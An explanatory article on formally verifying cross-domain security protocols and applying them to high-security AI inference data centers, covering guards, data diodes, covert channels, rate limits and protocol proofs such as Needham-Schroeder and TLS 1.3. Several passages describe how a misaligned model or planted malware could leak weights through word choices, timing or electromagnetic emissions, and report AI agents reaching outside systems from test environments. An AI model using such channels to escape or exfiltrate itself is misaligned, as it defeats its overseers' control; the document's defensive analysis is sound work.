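# Formal verification of cross-domain security protocols, and how well verified components hold up in practice

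## What is a cross-domain protocol, and what does it mean to verify one?

A cross-domain protocol is a set of rules and messages that governs which data may pass between computer systems that must otherwise stay isolated. A domain is an isolated set of machines, programs and data with its own security policy. Armed forces and intelligence services use these protocols to move messages between classified and open networks, and operators of critical infrastructure use them to protect sensitive control systems. Formal verification checks a protocol, or the hardware and software that carry it out, by mathematical proof, and a computer program checks every step of the proof.

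The subject has recently become relevant to AI. The machines that run a trained model hold its weights, the numbers that make up the model, but must also take outside requests and return answers. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, 2026) proposes protecting these machines with strict partitioning, one-way links and formally verified "cross-realm protocols", RAND's name for cross-domain protocols. The design aims at Security Level 5, the highest of RAND's five levels for protecting AI models. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes that level as one that could plausibly defeat top-priority operations by the world's most capable attackers, backed by state resources. RAND holds that operators can build such facilities today from proven technologies, but recommends starting with detailed design and prototypes.

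### High, Low and the guard

Suppose a military site has two domains. High holds secrets, including the personnel files, and Low connects to the open internet. The gatehouse, whose terminals are on Low, has to know whether to admit a visitor, so it sends High a request with a six-digit number and a name. A program on High looks up the file and replies with the same number and one word, ADMIT or REFUSE. A component between the domains, called a guard, inspects each message and either passes or blocks it. This guard lets a reply down to Low only if it consists of the number of an open request followed by one of the two words.

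The simplest protection for High would be an air gap, with no connection to anything. That works as long as nobody on High needs anything from Low or has to send anything to it. Once people at the gatehouse need their answers, somebody has to carry them. *vCDS*, a cross-domain system design by Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues at the US Air Force and universities, describes the usual result: operators switch between two workstations, maintain two sets of equipment, and move data across the gap on removable devices. The memory stick then links the domains just as a cable would, and any checks depend on the person carrying it.

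Traffic in either direction can do harm. The Australian Signals Directorate, in *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019), lists the main threats. Somebody on Low can send up a file that damages or takes over a machine on High. Somebody on High can leak secrets to Low, deliberately or by accident. An attacker can also combine the two by sending up malicious software that sends secrets back along the return path.

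A data diode, a link that carries data in only one direction, deals with part of this. If it runs from Low to High, High can collect data and secrets can't leak back over the link, but malicious files can still get in. If it runs from High to Low, it keeps malicious software out of High but doesn't stop secrets from leaking. (A diode also breaks ordinary network connections, which rely on acknowledgements from the far end, so software on each side has to end one connection and start another.) The gatehouse needs requests to go up and answers to come down. Two diodes pointing in opposite directions, with nothing inspecting the data, would let an attacker send malicious files up and bring secrets down. The Australian agency therefore warns against relying on a diode with no other enforcement.

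The guard adds the missing check on content. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends blocking everything by default and passing only data that matches a predefined description of good data. This rule is easy to apply to the gatehouse reply. Without the check on the request number, a hostile program on High could hide nearly twenty secret bits in each six-digit number. The rule is much harder to apply to word-processor files or video, because there are practically unlimited ways to hide data inside valid data of a complex type.

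Even the gatehouse reply can leak information. A hostile program on High can answer every request correctly, but quickly to signal a 0 and slowly to signal a 1. After 256 replies it has sent out a complete 256-bit encryption key, and the guard has passed only legal messages. This is a covert channel, a path that carries information although nobody meant it for communication. The guard could prevent most of the leak by releasing each reply exactly five seconds after the request, but then everyone would have to wait five seconds. For complex data, the agency believes a cross-domain system can reduce the capacity of covert channels but is unlikely to eliminate them.

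A cross-domain solution, the industry's term for the whole installation, usually includes content filters, malware scanners, isolated machines that open suspect files to see what they do, identity management and logging, as well as guards and diodes. All of these are targets. An attacker may try to make the guard fail in a way that leaves the path open, tamper with it before delivery, or attack the clock and logs it depends on. According to Digital Watch's summary, *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre treats the arrangement as a pipeline of functions that builds confidence in data as it moves between zones, and a proof about the guard covers only one stage of that pipeline.

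### Specification, program, proof and checker

Formal verification starts from a specification, a precise statement of what a system must do. The gatehouse guard's specification might require that, for every message *m* that arrives from High and every set *R* of open requests, the guard sends either *m* or nothing, and sends *m* only if *m* is a number in *R* followed by ADMIT or REFUSE.

Verification also needs something to verify, either the program itself or a mathematical model of the design, and a proof. If the guard's program has only one instruction that sends anything to Low, and can reach it only after finding the message on the list of legal replies, then no possible input can make it send an illegal message. For real software, the proof has to follow every branch and loop and becomes far too long for a person to check reliably, so a program called a proof checker confirms that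 each step follows from the ones before.

Testing works by sampling. A tester feeds messages to the guard and looks at what comes out. A message of sixteen bytes can take 2^128 values, about 3.4 × 10^38, and a tester who tried a billion of them every second would need some 10^22 years, without yet having varied the set of open requests. Code review gets closer to proof, since a reviewer reasons about the program, but a reviewer can overlook a case and nothing catches the omission. Attack exercises share the weakness. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, observed that a team of friendly attackers can reveal flaws, but that if the team fails, the only honest conclusion is that the state of the system is unknown. (No team that Anderson's panel knew of had yet failed.)

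A proof has its own weak points. Potts, Bourquin and colleagues (2014), in *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels*, name three assumptions behind every formal verification.

- The model must represent the real system faithfully. If the proof treats memory as something that only the guard can write to, and a network card can also write to it, the theorem is true of a machine that nobody owns.
- The specification must express what people actually want. The one given above has a hole: a guard that blocks every message satisfies it perfectly. A usable version needs a second clause that obliges the guard to pass legal replies.
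- The proof tool must be sound. This is probably the least worrying of the three with a well-built tool. Isabelle, a widely used one, concentrates the code on which soundness depends in a relatively small core, and it can export proofs for a separate, simpler checker to confirm.

Under this scheme, Potts and colleagues would still use testing to check whether the assumptions hold, which no proof about the model can establish.

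### Three things that "verified" can refer to

Potts and colleagues also complain that people use the word "verified" for claims of very different strength, from one property of a very abstract model, checked with an unsound tool, to the full correctness of the machine code. They work for General Dynamics, which sells systems of this kind, and for NICTA, the Australian research institute that verified the seL4 kernel, so they have an interest in a strict standard. Even so, they sensibly propose that anyone who calls a system verified should state exactly what the proof covers and what it assumes.

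In a cross-domain system, the proof may be about the design of the message exchange, the code that implements it, or the isolation beneath that code. The gatehouse example shows how each of these can fail while another still works.

Suppose the developers have proved that the guard's code meets its specification, but the design places no limit on questions. An intruder at a gatehouse terminal could send up every name in the telephone book and rebuild the secret list of cleared people from the ADMIT replies. Each reply would be correct, because the flaw is in the message exchange rather than the code.

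Now suppose the designers repair this, allow one question for each visitor who is physically at the gate, and prove that the new exchange reveals nothing beyond the answer. The programmer who implements it compares the start of each reply with the list of legal replies, as the design demands, but then sends the whole 64-byte block of memory that holds the reply. A hostile program on High can put any data in the fifty or so bytes after the answer. The proof of the design still holds because the design doesn't include those bytes.

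Finally, the exchange and the code may both be correct, but the guard, the lookup program and the network software for Low may share one processor. A small operating system core, the kernel, then has to keep them apart. If the network software can read the lookup program's memory, the secrets leave without passing through the guard. This can happen even if the kernel has no bugs. Daughety, Pendleton and colleagues, in *Auditing a Software-Defined Cross Domain Solution Architecture*, point out that the guarantees of a verified base hold only if the access rights are configured correctly, so they built a tool to check the configuration. Isolation also doesn't correct a faulty guard. A perfectly verified kernel will still deliver the overlong reply along the permitted channel, because its task is to deliver what the guard sends.

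### Trusted computing base, verification boundary, assurance

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software whose failure could break the security policy. At the gatehouse, it includes the guard's program, the kernel, the processor and the settings that determine which program may reach which memory. For the wording of replies, the lookup program on High can stay outside the trusted computing base, because the guard blocks anything other than an allowed reply. Designers add guards largely so that a program too large to verify doesn't have to be trustworthy.

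The verification boundary is the line between code that machine-checked proofs cover and code that people trust without them. It rarely coincides with the edge of the trusted computing base, and an early American guard shows how different the two can be. Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, describes the ACCAT Guard, which passed messages freely from a low system to a high one but showed every message in the other direction to a human Security Watch Officer, who decided whether to release it. The guard ran on KSOS, a security kernel that allowed information to flow only upward. Releasing messages downward, the delicate part of the job, therefore required "trusted processes", programs with a special privilege to bypass the kernel's rule. Verifying these programs took far more resources than planned, and Rushby doubted that the kernel had contributed much to the guard's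 security. The proofs about KSOS also mostly covered its high-level specification, and its developers supplied only "illustrative" proofs for the implementation.

Assurance is justified confidence that a system enforces its security policy. Proofs contribute to it, as do tests of the assumptions, checks of the configuration and control over who supplied the parts. A wrong setting is enough to void a proof's guarantee for an installed system, as Daughety and colleagues' own auditing tool implies. Their claim in both of their papers that proven trustworthiness cannot be broken is therefore true of a theorem but too strong for an installed system. Their 2021 complaint about the market is more persuasive. They wrote that existing cross-domain solutions rested on trusted computing bases without any formal proof, and that outsiders could see neither the specifications nor the evaluation results,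 which means buyers have to rely on someone else's judgment.

Most of these ideas go back to two works. Anderson described the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. It must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyze completely. A commercial operating system of the day, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, was far too large to meet the last requirement. Anderson also asked for separate proof that the model is secure and a demonstration that the implementation matches it. Nine years later Rushby, with systems like the ACCAT Guard in mind, proposed taking policy out of the kernel altogether. He suggested designing a secure system as separate boxes joined by a few wires, and putting the policy into the few boxes that need it. His example was a network encryption device in which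 message headers bypass the encryption unit, and a small "censor" on the bypass checks that nothing else travels with them. The censor is the only software in the device with a security-critical task. If all the boxes have to share one processor, a separation kernel reproduces the boxes and wires and does nothing more. One such kernel was already running in Britain on a PDP-11/34 minicomputer, and occupied about 5,000 words of memory.

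## What must the boundaries of an AI data center guarantee?

The gatehouse had one secret list to protect, but an AI data center that answers requests holds several kinds of secrets. These belong to different people and differ in size by a factor of billions.

The model weights are the largest asset that the boundaries must protect. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which introduced the five security levels, covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. Reproducing a leading model without them takes its data, its algorithms and a great deal of computing power. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has the weights, however, needs only the model's architecture and enough computing power to run it. The defender's one advantage is that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes and are slow to move.

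Algorithms are far smaller than model weights. In his talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that a valuable algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain such know-how, and some of it can get out through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Network boundaries can't fully protect these secrets, because engineers can remember them.

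Users also have secrets to protect. For example, a ministry that asks a model to summarize a classified file wants to hide the file from other customers and perhaps from the company that runs the machines. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Guo and Tomlinson (2026) describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in which users want to protect their data, model owners want to protect their weights and algorithms, and operators want to protect their facility against malicious code from a customer.

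An attacker can also do harm without stealing anything, by altering the model or its answers. Thiergart expects sabotage to matter more as rival countries catch up, because a rival with an equally good model gains little from copying yours but a lot from slowing you down. So the boundary has to keep secrets in, keep out anything that could change the model, and return each answer unaltered to the user who asked for it.

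### Attackers outside and inside

RAND's security levels grade a facility by the attackers it can withstand. In Thiergart's plain-language version, a Level 1 facility can withstand amateurs, a Level 3 facility can withstand cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and a Level 5 facility can withstand a state that has made it a priority target. In their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues describe the Level 5 attacker as an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They wrote the standard for the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that wants AI companies to be able to reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology acknowledges in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that current best practices at frontier AI companies don't reach Level 5.

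RAND's security levels rest on expert judgment. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, collected 38 ways an attacker could get the weights, and had experts estimate which class of attacker could carry out each one. This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it doesn't produce a specification. Before anyone can prove that a facility meets Level 5, the way one can prove that a guard passes only legal replies, somebody has to turn the level into precise statements about particular components.

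Some attackers may already be inside the facility. Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model that tries to copy itself out as a type of insider, although their first draft contains no measures specific to that threat. Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents had reached outside systems from misconfigured test environments. Whether the program trying to leak data is the model or malware planted by a foreign service makes little difference to the design of a boundary. The cautious assumption is that everything inside the boundary, except the few components that enforce the policy, may be hostile.

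### RAND's secure inference data center

The facility that RAND proposed in August 2026 would run already trained models. Its partitions, data diodes and verified cross-realm protocols are meant to protect the confidentiality and integrity of the weights, the algorithms, and the data that users send and receive. RAND's 2024 goal was much narrower and left out integrity and users' data.

RAND calls its design method "concept-to-circuit", which suggests that designers carry the security requirements from the first idea of the facility down to its hardware. They include only minimal, purpose-built features, and use formal methods for the components that need high assurance. Having fewer features makes verification easier because there is less to prove, just as the gatehouse guard was easy to specify because it accepted only two words.

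RAND admits that the result won't suit most customers, because connectivity is limited, the software is fixed, and few people can get physical access. It recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixing the software is a sacrifice, but it helps the proofs, because a proof covers one version of a program and somebody has to check whether it still holds after an update. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether a model could go on answering requests at Level 5. RAND seems to think it could, for customers who can accept these restrictions.

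RAND's public summary doesn't specify the messages in the cross-realm protocols, the properties the proofs should establish, or how much data may leave. RAND claims that proven technologies are enough, but this is less convincing because other sources are less confident about the components.

Thiergart and colleagues found gaps in current AI accelerators, the specialized chips that run the models. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation depends on a feature of the host processor, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. They base their standard on NIST's general catalog of security controls, which notes that the advanced filtering of high-assurance guards is generally not available off the shelf. These statements don't contradict RAND's, since a technology can be proven without being for sale, but they make RAND's call for prototypes more persuasive than its confidence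 that everything is ready.

### An example gateway

The guarantees are easier to discuss using a simplified gateway between two domains. The inside domain holds the weights and the inference machines, which run the model, and users' requests arrive in the outside domain. Data can cross between the two in three places.

- Requests enter over a one-way link. Each request consists of a number and plain text of limited length. A parser, a program that checks the format of incoming data and splits it into its parts, rejects everything else.
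- Answers leave through a filter and then over a second one-way link. The filter passes an answer only if it consists of the number of an open request and plain text of limited length. It reads the request numbers directly from the incoming link, so the inference machines can't invent them.
- Weights arrive by a separate path, on encrypted drives that two people carry in. The drives never leave again.

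These have to be the only paths. Guo and Tomlinson describe another that a designer could easily forget. Servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small service processor that lets administrators restart the machine, change its settings and update its firmware remotely. It works independently of the operating system and connects to a separate management network. If that network were connected to Outside, an attacker could bypass both links and the filter. Thiergart and colleagues also consider it possible that an advanced model could send messages without a cable by modulating its hardware's electromagnetic emissions, and they require shielded racks for the machines that process the most sensitive models.

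### Why two one-way links still make a conversation

Suppose an attacker Outside sends a request that exploits a bug in the inference software and plants a program there. The program hides a piece of the weights in an ordinary-looking answer, which the filter lets through. The attacker extracts the piece and hides an instruction in the next request, perhaps to resend a piece that arrived damaged. The attacker and the program can now exchange messages for as long as the attacker wants, even though no cable in the building carries data in both directions.

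With a single inbound diode and no other path, one could hope to prove that nothing on Inside affects anything Outside. With the gateway, that statement is false, and better diodes wouldn't make it true, because a useful answer has to depend on the request, and the user's next request will often depend on the answer. One can still prove narrower claims, such as that every answer goes through the filter and that data never leaves faster than a fixed rate.

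The diodes are still useful because they prevent an attacker who takes over the parser from sending anything back along the request link, which has no filter. They also block acknowledgments and error messages, which the attacker could otherwise use to signal. In effect, they force all outgoing data through one place that designers can make small and verify.

The filter can't close the remaining channel, because the same answer can be worded in too many ways. If a hostile program can choose between two equally good words, such as "big" and "large", once in every ten words, a 500-word answer carries 50 hidden bits, and six answers are enough to leak a 256-bit encryption key. Unless the filter runs the model itself, it can't determine which word an honest model would have chosen.

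### How long a theft would take

The gateway can't stop every leak, so the rate at which data can leak matters. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 × 10^12 bits. Dividing that size by the speed of the outgoing link gives the shortest time in which all the weights could leave. Fast one-way links are ordinary products. Arbit Cyber Defence Systems' *Arbit Data Diode 10GbE Security Target Lite* (2025) describes an optical diode whose name refers to Ethernet at 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). The table compares that speed with 1 megabit per second (Mbit/s) and 1 kilobit per second (kbit/s).

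| What leaves | Size in bits | At 10 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 1 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion one-byte weights | 8 × 10^12 | 13 minutes | 93 days | 250 years |
| A user's document of 250,000 characters | 2 × 10^6 | 0.2 milliseconds | 2 seconds | 33 minutes |
| Forty lines of code, 1,500 characters | 12,000 | 1 microsecond | 12 milliseconds | 12 seconds |
| An encryption key | 256 | 26 nanoseconds | 0.26 milliseconds | a quarter of a second |

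Limiting the rate at which data can leave the data center is an excellent defense against theft of model weights. Thiergart and colleagues require a hardware-enforced limit on all data leaving a Weight Enclave, their name for the isolated part of the network that holds the most sensitive models. They treat it as a hard cap that still works if an attacker has got past every other control. The defense depends on the model being much larger than the useful output, and they don't specify the threshold.

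Choosing that threshold is difficult because the limit also applies to legitimate answers. An English word with its space takes about six characters, or 48 bits, so a 1 Mbit/s link carries about 20,000 words a second, enough for about a thousand users at 20 words a second each. At 1 kbit/s, leaking the weights would take 250 years, but the data center could serve only one user. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity, for example by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, combining results before they leave, or moving data-intensive systems into the enclave.

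If a good filter let hostile software hide only 50 bits in each 500-word answer, a 1 Mbit/s link would leak about 2 kbit/s, and the theft would take about 120 years instead of 93 days. That estimate depends on how cleverly the attacker hides data, whereas the 93-day figure depends only on the link speed, assuming one byte per weight and a single gateway. A cruder copy, at half a byte per weight, would take half as long. If ten gateways serve copies of the same model, the attacker can send a different tenth of the weights through each and finish in nine days, so the limit has to cover all the copies together.

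An attacker can also copy a model's behavior without stealing its weights. In the distillation attack that Guo and Tomlinson describe, the attacker sends the model large numbers of ordinary queries and trains a cheaper imitation on the answers. Each message follows the filter's rules, so the filter lets it through. A speed limit slows the attack, but operators mostly have to rely on recording queries and looking for suspicious patterns.

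A speed limit is nearly useless for protecting small secrets. To keep a 256-bit key from leaking in full within a year, the gateway would have to release no more than one bit every 34 hours. The key is also as valuable as the weights to anyone who has copied one of the encrypted drives on its way in. The only good protection is to make sure that the machines that write the answers can't read the key. Thiergart and colleagues therefore require accelerators to store keys in a separate secure element that the host computer can't access. The same reasoning applies to users' documents. If the program that answers one user can read another user's text, neither the filter nor the speed limit will reliably stop that text from leaking. Proofs of isolation can help most here, since they could rule out that access altogether.

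### Who requires proofs?

Of the three proposals, only RAND's makes formal verification part of the design. Its proofs apply only to the cross-realm protocols and the high-assurance components.

Thiergart and colleagues rely on isolation, testing and signatures. Their network has no external connections, so it suits a company that uses its models for internal research better than one that sells answers to the public. Only software that has passed testing and carries a valid signature may run inside a Weight Enclave. None of their controls requires a formal proof. They come closest to requiring one when they discuss composition attacks, in which a compromised host computer combines several permitted operations into one that leaks data. One of their suggested remedies is to run only fused kernels (here, larger programs for the accelerator that combine many small operations) that have been "verified"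 not to leak data, alone or in combination. They don't define what would count as verification, and Potts and colleagues would want to know exactly what such a check covers and what it assumes.

The draft states the limits of its protections more clearly for incoming data. It calls for operators to hold all external data in a separate staging area until it passes screening, but acknowledges that the best available screening isn't sufficient against sophisticated attackers. Similarly, a proof about the example gateway's parser could establish that every request has the right format, but not that the text is harmless to the model that reads it.

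Guo and Tomlinson write for a broader range of data centers, including those that many customers share. They divide the facility into zones for computing, storage, access and management, and place an "AI gateway" in the access zone to receive requests. They treat limits on the speed of incoming and outgoing data as optional for some high-security sites, and mention neither data diodes nor formal proofs. They recommend "verification-by-design", by which they mean testing, monitoring and compliance checks from the earliest stages of development. A buyer who compares their draft with RAND's proposal could easily confuse the two kinds of verification.

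Their gateway routes requests, balances the load, counts usage, filters content and checks the model's reasoning, all at what they call a critical security chokepoint. This makes it far too large to meet Anderson's requirement that such a component be small enough to analyze completely. An operator could still use both approaches by keeping the large gateway Outside, where it handles customers and traffic, and placing a small verified filter between it and the weights. A bug in the gateway might then expose users' requests or interrupt the service, but it wouldn't open a path around the filter.

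## How is a message exchange between domains proved secure?

The drives that bring the weights into the example gateway hold encrypted data, so the inference machine needs a key to read them. Suppose a key server in another domain holds this key. Before the key is released, the key server has to check that the request comes from the inference machine, and the inference machine has to check that it is talking to the key server. They do this with a handshake, a short exchange of messages in which each side gives evidence of its identity and both agree on a fresh secret key for the rest of the connection.

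A handshake can be insecure even when an attacker can't break its encryption, because the attacker can still hold messages back, replay old ones, send them to the wrong machine, or run two handshakes at once and use replies from one in the other. Nobody can test every combination, since there is no limit to how many handshakes an attacker can run side by side. Researchers therefore use symbolic proofs, which treat messages as formulas, and computational proofs, which treat them as strings of bits and put an upper limit on the attacker's chance of success.

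### An attacker who controls the network

The symbolic approach goes back to Dolev and Yao. In *On the Security of Public Key Protocols* (1983), they noted that public-key encryption usually works against someone who only listens, but that an "active saboteur" who impersonates a user or alters messages can still break a badly designed protocol. In the model now named after them, the attacker controls the whole network, sees every message, and can block, change, redirect or replay it.

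Messages in this model are terms, expressions built from names, keys and random numbers. If *m* and *n* are terms, so are the pair (*m*, *n*) and {*m*}*k*, which stands for *m* encrypted with the key *k*. Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (1996), writes *S* ⊢ *m* when an attacker who has seen the set of terms *S* can produce *m*, and gives rules that amount to these:

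- If *m* is in *S*, then *S* ⊢ *m*.
- *S* ⊢ (*m*, *n*) exactly when *S* ⊢ *m* and *S* ⊢ *n*.
- If *S* ⊢ *m* and *S* ⊢ *k*, then *S* ⊢ {*m*}*k*.
- If *S* ⊢ {*m*}*k* and *S* ⊢ *k*⁻¹, the key that undoes *k*, then *S* ⊢ *m*.

The attacker can read an encrypted message only by using the last rule. Without *k*⁻¹, the attacker can copy and forward {*m*}*k* but learns nothing about *m*. This assumes perfect encryption, which no real cipher provides. In *Verifying cryptographic protocols, I*, Paulson (2022) defends the assumption on the grounds that no protocol could be secure if encryption failed, and that the attacks of interest bypass encryption.

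### Three messages that stood for 17 years

Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder set out the principles of cryptographic protocols in 1978. In one of their protocols, each machine has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages to it, and a private key, which only that machine can use to decrypt them. The full protocol has seven messages, four of which only fetch public keys from a server. In the other three, the letter after the braces shows whose public key the sender uses.

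1. A sends B {Na, A}B.
2. B sends A {Na, Nb}A.
3. A sends B {Nb}B.

Na is a nonce, a random number that A generates for this session. Only B can decrypt the first message, so when Na comes back, A has evidence that B is at the other end. The third message seems to give B the same evidence about A. The two machines now share two secret numbers and can make a session key from them.

Suppose A is the inference machine, B is the key server, and an attacker has taken over I, a logging server with its own keys. When A connects to I for ordinary reasons, the attacker starts a second session with B.

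| Step | Sender and receiver | Message | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to I | {Na, A}I | A opens a normal session with the logging server |
| 2 | I to B, posing as A | {Na, A}B | The attacker decrypts A's message and encrypts it again for B |
| 3 | B to A, intercepted by I | {Na, Nb}A | The attacker can't read B's reply |
| 4 | I to A | {Na, Nb}A | The attacker passes the reply on unchanged, as if it came from I |
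| 5 | A to I | {Nb}I | A finds its own nonce in the reply, as expected, and sends Nb back |
| 6 | I to B, posing as A | {Nb}B | B accepts the attacker as A |

The attacker gets B's nonce without breaking any encryption. A decrypts it for the attacker, because B's reply has exactly the form that A expects from I. If B now encrypts the drive key with a session key made from Na and Nb, the attacker can read the drive key.

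Lowe's repair adds B's name to B's reply, which becomes {Na, Nb, B}A. When the attacker passes this on in step 4, A finds B's name where it expects I's, and stops.

Lowe found the flaw 17 years after the protocol was published. In the meantime, Burrows, Abadi and Needham, who had co-designed the protocol, published a security proof that Lowe calls incorrect. Experts reasoning by hand missed the flaw even though the protocol has only three messages, and modern protocols have many more, along with options and retries.

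### What the tools prove, and how they search

Proving a protocol secure first requires defining "secure" in terms of runs. A run is a complete history of the network, including any number of sessions and everything the attacker did between them. The protocol has a property only if every possible run has it.

Secrecy means that if a machine installs a session key *k* during a run, the attacker cannot derive *k* at any time in that run. Agreement means that whenever B finishes a session apparently with A, A was earlier running the protocol apparently with B, and both hold the same values for the nonces and keys. Lowe's attack violates agreement because B finishes a session apparently with A while A has only been talking to I. Injective agreement is stronger because it also requires each of B's sessions to match a different session of A's. Without this requirement, an attacker could record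 an authorized request for the drive key and replay it a week later.

Lowe checked the protocol with FDR, a program that compares the runs of a model with the runs that a specification allows. The checks usually took less than two minutes. FDR could only handle a small system, in which one A and one B each took part in a single session. Lowe therefore proved by hand that any attack on a larger system running the repaired protocol would imply an attack on the small one.

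Tamarin and ProVerif, two widely used tools, handle an unlimited number of sessions directly. A Tamarin user describes the protocol as rules of the form "a machine in this state that receives this message moves to that state and sends that reply". To prove that a key stays secret, Tamarin assumes that the attacker has learned it and works backwards through the steps that could have led there. Somebody must have sent the key, or a message from which the attacker could extract it, and some rule must have produced that message. If every possibility ends in a contradiction, those contradictions together prove that the key stays secret. If one leads to a possible run of the protocol, Tamarin displays that run as an attack. The search may also never end, and then the user has to guide it with intermediate results called helper lemmas.

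ProVerif translates the protocol into logical statements of the form "if the attacker has *x*, the attacker can get *y*", and looks for a chain of these statements that ends with the attacker getting the secret. The translation doesn't record how many times each step has happened, so ProVerif can report an attack that couldn't occur. When it finds no chain, the proof is still valid.

All of this depends on what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. Lowe warns that his proof no longer holds if the encryption method lets an attacker cut an encrypted message into separately encrypted pieces, which the common technique of cipher block chaining can allow. An attacker who could also replace the last piece of B's reply, which contains B's name, with one containing I's name could carry out the original attack again.

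### Putting a number on the attacker's chances

Some ciphers leak in ways that these rules can't express. Prost (2023), in *Introduction à la sécurité informatique*, points to a cipher that adds the key to the message, used twice with the same key. Suppose the gatehouse guard encrypted two replies in this way, padded to the same length, as *c*₁ = *m*₁ ⊕ *K* and *c*₂ = *m*₂ ⊕ *K*, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. Then *c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = *m*₁ ⊕ *m*₂, and the key has dropped out. An eavesdropper who sees the first visitor walk in knows that *m*₁ was ADMIT and can calculate the second reply. In the basic symbolic model both replies are still secret, because the eavesdropper never gets *K*. (Without the padding, the eavesdropper could simply have counted letters, which symbolic models usually ignore as well.)

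A computational proof works with actual bits and allows the attacker to be any program with a limited amount of computing time. It takes the form of a game. The attacker interferes with as many sessions as the limits allow, then receives either a real session key or a random string of the same length, and has to guess which it is. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so what matters is how far the attacker can get above one half, known as the attacker's advantage. A typical theorem for *q* sessions with *n*-bit nonces has roughly this form:

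advantage against the protocol ≤ *q*² / 2^(*n*+1) + *q* × (advantage against the cipher)

The first term covers the chance that two sessions draw the same nonce, which could let an attacker replay an old message. Symbolic models assume that fresh nonces always differ, so they leave this chance out. For 100,000 sessions with 32-bit nonces, the chance of a repeat is about 69%, and the handshake would be unsafe even though Tamarin had proved it secure. With 256-bit nonces, the chance is below 10^-67.

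The second term comes from a reduction. The researcher shows how to turn any program that wins the game into one that breaks the cipher, so if nobody can break the cipher, nobody can win the game. The loss in this conversion matters in practice. Suppose a proof multiplies the cipher's risk by the square of the number of sessions. If an attacker's advantage against the cipher is at most 2^-128, then after 2^40 sessions the proof only limits the advantage against the protocol to 2^-48. An operator who wants a stronger guarantee from the proof would have to choose longer keys. Davis, Diemert and colleagues gave the first "tight" proofs, which avoid such losses, for a handshake widely used by small connected devices in *On the Concrete Security of TLS 1.3 PSK Mode*.

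Computational proofs are harder to write. People traditionally wrote them by hand, although a tool called CryptoVerif now automates part of the work. For a protocol with many options, a symbolic proof that covers all of them can be more useful than a computational proof of one. Researchers can also combine the two approaches. Backes, Pfitzmann and Waidner (2008) built a library of idealized encryption operations that can be used like Dolev and Yao's terms, along with a real implementation that they proved secure under active attack. They used this library to show that Lowe's repaired protocol is secure when built from standard, provably secure ciphers.

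### TLS 1.3

TLS protects most connections on the web. Until version 1.2, the working group that maintains it mostly patched the protocol after attacks appeared. After a series of practical attacks from 2011 onward, the group began drafting version 1.3 in 2014 and invited researchers to analyze the drafts before release.

This revealed attacks on TLS 1.3 while the design was still easy to change. In *Automated Analysis and Verification of TLS 1.3* (2016), Cremers, Horvat, Scott and van der Merwe modeled draft 10 in Tamarin and showed that it met its main goals. When they added a planned option that let a server authenticate the client after the handshake, they found an attack that depended on how several kinds of handshake interacted. Another team used ProVerif on draft 18 and found an "unknown key share" attack, in which two machines hold the same key but at least one has the wrong identity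 for the other.

The most thorough of these symbolic studies, *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3* (Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, 2017), came near the end of the design. It modeled draft 21 with all its handshakes running together and an attacker who could also steal signing keys, previously shared keys and the temporary secrets of individual sessions. The team worked out which thefts each security property could survive. A thief who gets a server's signing key today still can't decrypt a session recorded yesterday. Stealing a previously shared key is worse, because it can expose earlier sessions that relied on that key alone. The modeling took about three months. The model needed more than 10 gigabytes of memory just to load, and one automatically generated proof ran to almost a million lines.

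One formal analysis of TLS 1.3 modeled six of the eight properties that the specification lists. It left out protection of the parties' identities and full protection against an attacker who forces both sides back to an older version or a weaker cipher. The analysis also found that a client can't tell whether the server has accepted its certificate. Suppose a server stores data from authenticated clients in a secure database and everything else in an open log. A client that sent its certificate and then began sending secrets would have them written to the log if the server hadn't accepted the certificate. The TLS working group left this problem to applications, so a designer who runs a cross-domain link over TLS 1.3 has to add an explicit confirmation that the server accepted the certificate.

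A year after TLS 1.3 was finalized, *Selfie* (Drucker and Gueron, 2019) described an attack on one way of using it. Two machines can authenticate each other with a pre-shared key, a secret installed on both beforehand, instead of certificates. Each machine treats any message made with the key as coming from the other. If a machine can act as both client and server, an attacker can send its opening message back to it. The machine's server side answers correctly because it has the key, and its client side accepts the answer as the other machine's. Drucker and Gueron demonstrated the attack on OpenSSL, a widely used TLS program.

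*Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019), by a researcher who worked on one of the proofs, explains how several teams of experts missed the attack. His team's symbolic models counted authentication as correct if the key connected any two of its legitimate holders, including a client connected to itself. Their computational models assumed that only one client and one server ever shared a key, a protection that the TLS specification didn't require.

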